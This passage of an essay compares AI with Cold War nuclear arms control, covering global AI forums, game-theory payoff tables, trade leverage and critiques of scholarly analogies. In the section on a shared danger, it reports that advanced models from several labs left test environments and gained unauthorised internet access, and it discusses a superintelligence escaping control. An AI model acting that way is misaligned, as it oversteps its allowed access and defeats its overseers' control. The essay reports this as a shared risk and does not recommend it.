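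China's proposed organisation would be closer to a development agency than to the IAEA. China has not offered to let it inspect Chinese laboratories or stop a dangerous training run. The plan could still appeal to governments that cannot afford American AI or fear losing access to it. American officials worry that a body in Shanghai would spread Chinese technology and standards. The United States has offered no comparable organisation.

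### What the wider forums can decide

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China and the United States were among the 28 countries that signed a declaration warning of possible "catastrophic" harm. Governments at the summit also commissioned an international scientific report on AI's risks. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to publish safety plans and to stop work on a model if they could not keep its risks below an agreed level.

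Later summits gave safety less attention. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President Vance told the meeting that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". A year later, in Delhi, the United States, China and more than 80 other countries endorsed a voluntary declaration that dealt mainly with spreading AI's benefits.

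In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two permanent forums, a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United States then changed course and voted against the panel's proposed members in February 2026. Only Paraguay joined it, and 117 countries voted in favor.

| Forum | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Issue declarations and collect promises from companies | Nobody has to keep the promises |
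| UN scientific panel | Report each year on the evidence | Cannot set policy or study military uses |
| UN Global Dialogue | Bring all member states together each year to discuss AI | Cannot adopt binding rules |
| General Assembly | Pass resolutions and create UN bodies | Its resolutions on AI do not bind members |
| Security Council | Order sanctions or authorise force | The United States and China can each veto its decisions |
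| G20 | Coordinate the largest economies | Needs consensus, and the United States opposes AI rules there |

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. The Council is the only one of these forums that can give orders to governments, but the United States and China can each veto any order that would bind them. Baruch tried to remove the same obstacle to the control of atomic weapons in 1946. A briefing can still be useful because it puts the companies' warnings on record with governments that do not test frontier models themselves.

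The UN scientific panel may have more lasting influence. In 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts produced a joint report on detecting nuclear tests. Governments have no similar report on AI, so each side can dismiss the other's evidence as propaganda. But the panel will have to rely heavily on what companies choose to share, and it cannot examine the military uses that Bessent says Trump and Xi discussed.

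Developing countries ask mainly for computing power, training and a fair share of the benefits, since most of them have no frontier AI companies to restrain. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed a fund of about $3 billion to help them, less than 0.5% of what the big American technology companies were on course to spend on AI in 2026. Support for limits is strongest on weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks on autonomous weapons, and Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

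A few smaller countries have some leverage over the leading powers. A Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the chips and memory that frontier AI needs. So far, the Dutch and Japanese governments have joined American controls on China without making their cooperation conditional on safety rules for American companies.

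## How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

When Cold War arms control worked, it applied to weapons that governments owned, paid for and never sold to the public. AI differs in most of these respects, but not every difference makes restraint harder.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons in the Cold War | Frontier AI | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A weapon, with electricity as a separate use | A general-purpose technology | Harder |
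| Owner | States | Mostly companies | Mixed |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Mostly private investors | Harder |
| Visibility of progress | Distant sensors detect many tests, and satellites count launchers | Anyone can test a released model, but unreleased models are hidden | Mixed |
| Speed of change | New weapons take years | New models take months | Harder |
| Number of actors | Five states by 1964 | A few companies in two countries lead, and many others can run open-weight models | Easier among the leaders, harder behind them |
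| Commercial value | Almost none | Very large | Harder |
| Acting against its makers' wishes | Accidents and unauthorised use only | Possible, and seen in tests | Easier, if both rivals believe it |
| Trade between the rivals | Small | Large | Mixed |

### Money, ownership and speed

The superpowers paid for their nuclear weapons out of public budgets, so a treaty that capped them could also save money. A cap on AI would cost companies profits and governments some of the growth they expect. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, cites an estimate of $14 quadrillion for the present value of the business opportunity in AI, and stresses how uncertain it is. Even a thousandth of that would roughly match what the United States spent on nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

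Investment in AI is already larger, relative to American GDP, than spending on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project took about 0.4 per cent of GDP in its peak year, while the $700 billion or more that the big technology companies were due to spend on AI in 2026 equals about 2 per cent. Private money can disappear quickly if investors lose confidence, which might slow AI without a treaty. But nobody could plan the timing, and an American market crash would not commit China to slowing down.

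Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, point out that trained models are software and that companies profit by making them widely available. Governments had no similar reason to distribute nuclear warheads.

A September 2026 Foreign Affairs article, published in Russian by Minval Politika as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, warns that AI companies are moving faster than governments can regulate them. Private ownership does make limits easier in one respect, because a president can restrict AI companies without disarming the state, whereas Kennedy had to win over his own generals before he could restrict nuclear tests. The companies can still hire lobbyists and pay for election campaigns, as they did in 2026.

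The speed of AI progress is a problem for negotiators. The first SALT agreements took two and a half years to negotiate. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, it would fall to less than a twelfth of its starting level in that time. A treaty could be out of date before anyone signed it unless it let officials revise its limits.

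### A danger that both rivals share

A nuclear weapon can go off by accident, but it does not evade its guards. AI agents have done something similar to that. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that advanced models left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Minval Politika.

If a superintelligence escaped its makers' control, it could harm both countries whichever of them had built it. Suppose that this would cost each country 20 in the units of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and that the chance of it happening is 10 per cent if one country races and 15 per cent if both do. The expected loss is then 2 with one racer and 3 with two. Subtracting these losses from the earlier payoffs gives:

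| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country restrains** | 4 | −2 |
| **Country races** | 3 | −1 |

The payoff from racing alone has fallen from 5 to 3, below the 4 that each side gets from mutual restraint. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too. But a country that expects its rival to race should still race, because holding back would not protect it from the rival's mistakes.

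The shared danger changes behaviour only if governments believe in it. In this example, a government that puts the risk from a single racer below 5 per cent would again prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. Trump, who in September dismissed fears about AI as a conspiracy, may well put the risk that low.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth thinks the situation is closer to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to light a match, but each can make an accident more likely.

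The game of Chicken fits AI only if one country could race fairly safely but two racing at once could not. A country racing alone would then come out ahead, so each would have a reason to convince the other that it won't back down. If a country racing alone could also easily lose control of its AI, the one that backed down might still suffer the catastrophe, and both would do better to reach an agreement before they start racing.

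### Trade as a lever

The United States and China traded about $580 billion of goods in 2024, while American trade with the Soviet Union peaked at about $4.5 billion, in 1979. When President Carter cancelled large grain sales after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviets bought grain elsewhere, and President Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981 under pressure from American farmers.

Trade with China lets each government punish cheating without attacking anyone. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if trade penalties cut a caught cheat's payoff from 2 to 1, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 1/3 to 1/4.

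The penalties would also hurt the country imposing them, so a rival may doubt the threat. Both governments also want to use the same leverage in disputes over tariffs and minerals. A country that already withholds its best chips has less left to threaten to withhold, although it can offer to sell them as a reward.

### What researchers use the comparison for

In a 2025 review, Hatz, of Uppsala University, explains why scholars keep returning to nuclear history despite these differences. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, combining "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA", and then checked reference lists for more. Hatz included only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear record. Works were excluded if they did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough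 depth, made no recommendations, or only sought to extend existing law to particular uses such as AI weapons.

The 43 remaining works fall into four groups, covering the early years of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The group on domestic safety rules is the newest and quite optimistic. Some writers in this group want AI developers to show in advance that their work keeps certain risks below agreed limits, as nuclear plant operators must. Others draw on the special liability rules for nuclear accidents.

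Few of these authors need AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. Hatz finds that they use the comparison to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and to get ambitious proposals taken seriously. Hatz argues that differences can also be useful, because they can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but it makes the comparison almost impossible to refute, because similarities and differences both count in its favour.

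The review's selection rules also limit the evidence. They would have excluded anyone who thinks nuclear history holds no lessons for AI, because that person would have had none to offer. The review therefore cannot be used to estimate how many experts accept the comparison.

Most scholars in the review avoid calling AI competition as a whole an "arms race" because AI has so many civilian uses, though they accept that there could be one in military AI. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) that combines an arms race with a race for a patent. In the model, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner, and races between closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. Parity with China could therefore make the race more dangerous until the two sides reach an agreement, even if it brings China into negotiations, as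 some hope, and makes a fair bargain easier to find.

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons is more critical, and argued in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. She thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: who controls the decision to use the technology, how safety differs in the two fields, and the Manhattan Project as a model for AI. She wants the government to have the time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

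Gibbons finds the comparison partly useful on the question of control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually help people harm millions. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's power, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. But a nuclear launch kills directly and within about half an hour, while the harm from a model comes later, through people who misuse it.

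Supporters of the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons argue that enemy missiles could be minutes away. No company has to release an AI model within minutes, so requiring a second approval would cost it some sales but would not leave the country defenceless. This difference strengthens the case for an outside check on AI companies.

The Foreign Affairs article also argues that the analogy gives nuclear controls too much credit, since their success is still in dispute, and that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* likens AI to a nuclear winter more than a nuclear war, because it disrupts society through uncertain chain reactions. If the harm arrives this way, there may never be a single shock that forces Congress to act.

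### Checking a scorecard

The bleakest comparison comes from Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance. Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI the worst on all of them. He chose the ratings himself, and several do not hold up:

| Dimension | Nuclear weapons | AI | Problem with the rating |
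|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | High, military | Extreme, military and economic | Little |
| Separating civilian use | Possible, by enrichment level | Impossible | Civilian enrichment plants can also make bomb material |
| Verification | Observable | Unobservable | Dasdan accepts elsewhere that tracking chips would make it partly possible |
| Cost to reputation | High | Low | His own text says nuclear weapons also bring prestige |
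| Barriers to entry | Very high | Low | He puts the cost of frontier AI at hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | None | Conventional forces are a poor substitute for deterring a nuclear attack |
| Time available | Decades | Years | The decades are how long governments took to agree, not how long they knew they had |
| Overlap of economic and military value | None | Complete | Mostly repeats the first row |

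The biological weapons rating is inconsistent too. Dasdan lists biological and chemical weapons together as observable and as successes of arms control, then cites research finding that verification failures made the biological treaty largely ineffective.

Dasdan also calculates a "Tragedy Index" of how hard it is for rivals to cooperate. He rates the number of actors, the harm each does to others, the pressure to race, the size of the shared loss and the difficulty of enforcement. Each gets 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and the index is the fifth root of their product. He rates transformative AI higher than nuclear rivalry on the number of actors (1,000 against 10), the pressure to race (10,000 against 1,000) and the difficulty of enforcement (10,000 against 1,000). He rates it lower on the harm each actor does to others (1,000 against 10,000) and the same on the shared loss (10,000). The index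 is 3,981 for transformative AI and 1,000 for nuclear rivalry.

In the paper's abstract, Dasdan describes AI's problem as orders of magnitude harder, but by this index it is about four times harder. He also gives today's AI competition an index of about 1,000, although his ratings for it produce 1,585.

AI and nuclear weapons differ by a total of three steps on the rating scale, and each step changes the index by a factor of about 1.6. If we lower the rating for the number of actors to 100, because only a few companies lead, and the ratings for the pressure to race and the difficulty of enforcement to 1,000 each, AI scores 1,000, the same as nuclear weapons. Bank runs also score 1,000, and governments have largely prevented them by insuring deposits.

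Dasdan offers the drone war in Ukraine as evidence that rivals under pressure ignore attempts at control. Within two years both sides went from using dozens of drones to thousands a month. But they had no agreement limiting drones, so the war shows how fast armies adopt a useful weapon, not how well rivals would obey a treaty. The main powers in Europe did show restraint under pressure in the Second World War, when they kept poison gas off the battlefield.

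His broader point about commerce is stronger than his numbers. Even if the United States and China settled their military rivalry, their companies would still want to sell better AI.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

In a social media post quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, the US Energy Department wrote that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". Critics think such language helps create the race it describes. Glickman, Kak and Myers West argue that it also benefits AI companies, because it makes limits on their power look unpatriotic.

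The first nuclear race grew partly out of a mistake. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts how the United States rushed to build the bomb for fear that Germany would have it first, although Hitler had decided in June 1942 against an all-out effort. American scientists could not have known that, so caution was reasonable until they had evidence. It is harder to defend continuing the project once the Allies had good evidence, by the end of 1944, that there was no German bomb. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left the project for that reason.

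Hostile language can change a country's decision in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where it would race anyway. In the first example, China needs to see at least a two-thirds chance of American restraint to hold back. If a belligerent speech lowered its estimate from 70 to 60 per cent, China would race.

The AI race had causes besides talk. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American companies would compete with one another even if China had no AI industry. Such talk probably does more damage in domestic politics, where opponents of a safety law can use it as an easy reply.

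Some critics of the AI race still see part of the Cold War as a model. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says Washington risks refighting the Cold War, but recommends that era's arms control agreements, rather than the Manhattan Project, as the precedent to follow.

### Being first or using it well

The same article argues that a country gains most by spreading AI through its economy and armed forces. It puts the American lead at only two to three months, well below Ferguson's estimate for models like Mythos, and says people have downloaded Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models more than 700 million times. It also says the American military is at a disadvantage in adopting AI quickly because it can take over a year to approve a supplier and its model. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* agrees that adoption matters more than topping benchmarks, because AI has no finish line equivalent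 to a moon landing.

Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even a crude one transforms its position, whereas AI's strategic value grows by degrees. This is a good objection to copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which depends on a clear line between having the bomb and not having it. It is a weaker objection to copying the superpowers' agreements with each other, because both already had the bomb and negotiated over numbers, ranges and defences, which are also matters of degree.

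If adoption matters more, restraint at the frontier should be easier to agree on. In the first example, a country that held back while its rival raced got 0. Suppose it gets 1.5 instead, because a few months' delay in training better models does little harm to an economy that uses the existing ones well. Restraint then requires only a 1/3 chance that the rival will hold back, down from 2/3. But this reasoning fails if Thiessen is right that a country that falls behind may never catch up. Mythos is a reason to take his argument seriously, since a model that finds software flaws can give its owner an advantage before anyone else has adopted anything.

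Maness (2026), a former nuclear planner, defends the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*. He concedes that AI "has no plutonium", but thinks governments can still restrict its most dangerous uses and control its scarce inputs. This approach works best while advanced chips remain scarce and necessary, but better training methods and open-weight models are making them less so.

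*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) draws a different lesson from nuclear history, arguing that governing AI at home is more urgent and should come before international frameworks. The American record mostly supports this view. Congress put the bomb programme under civilian control in 1946, 17 years before the first nuclear agreement with Moscow. But Congress was regulating a monopoly that the government already owned, and it didn't have to consider whether the Soviet Union would sell a substitute.
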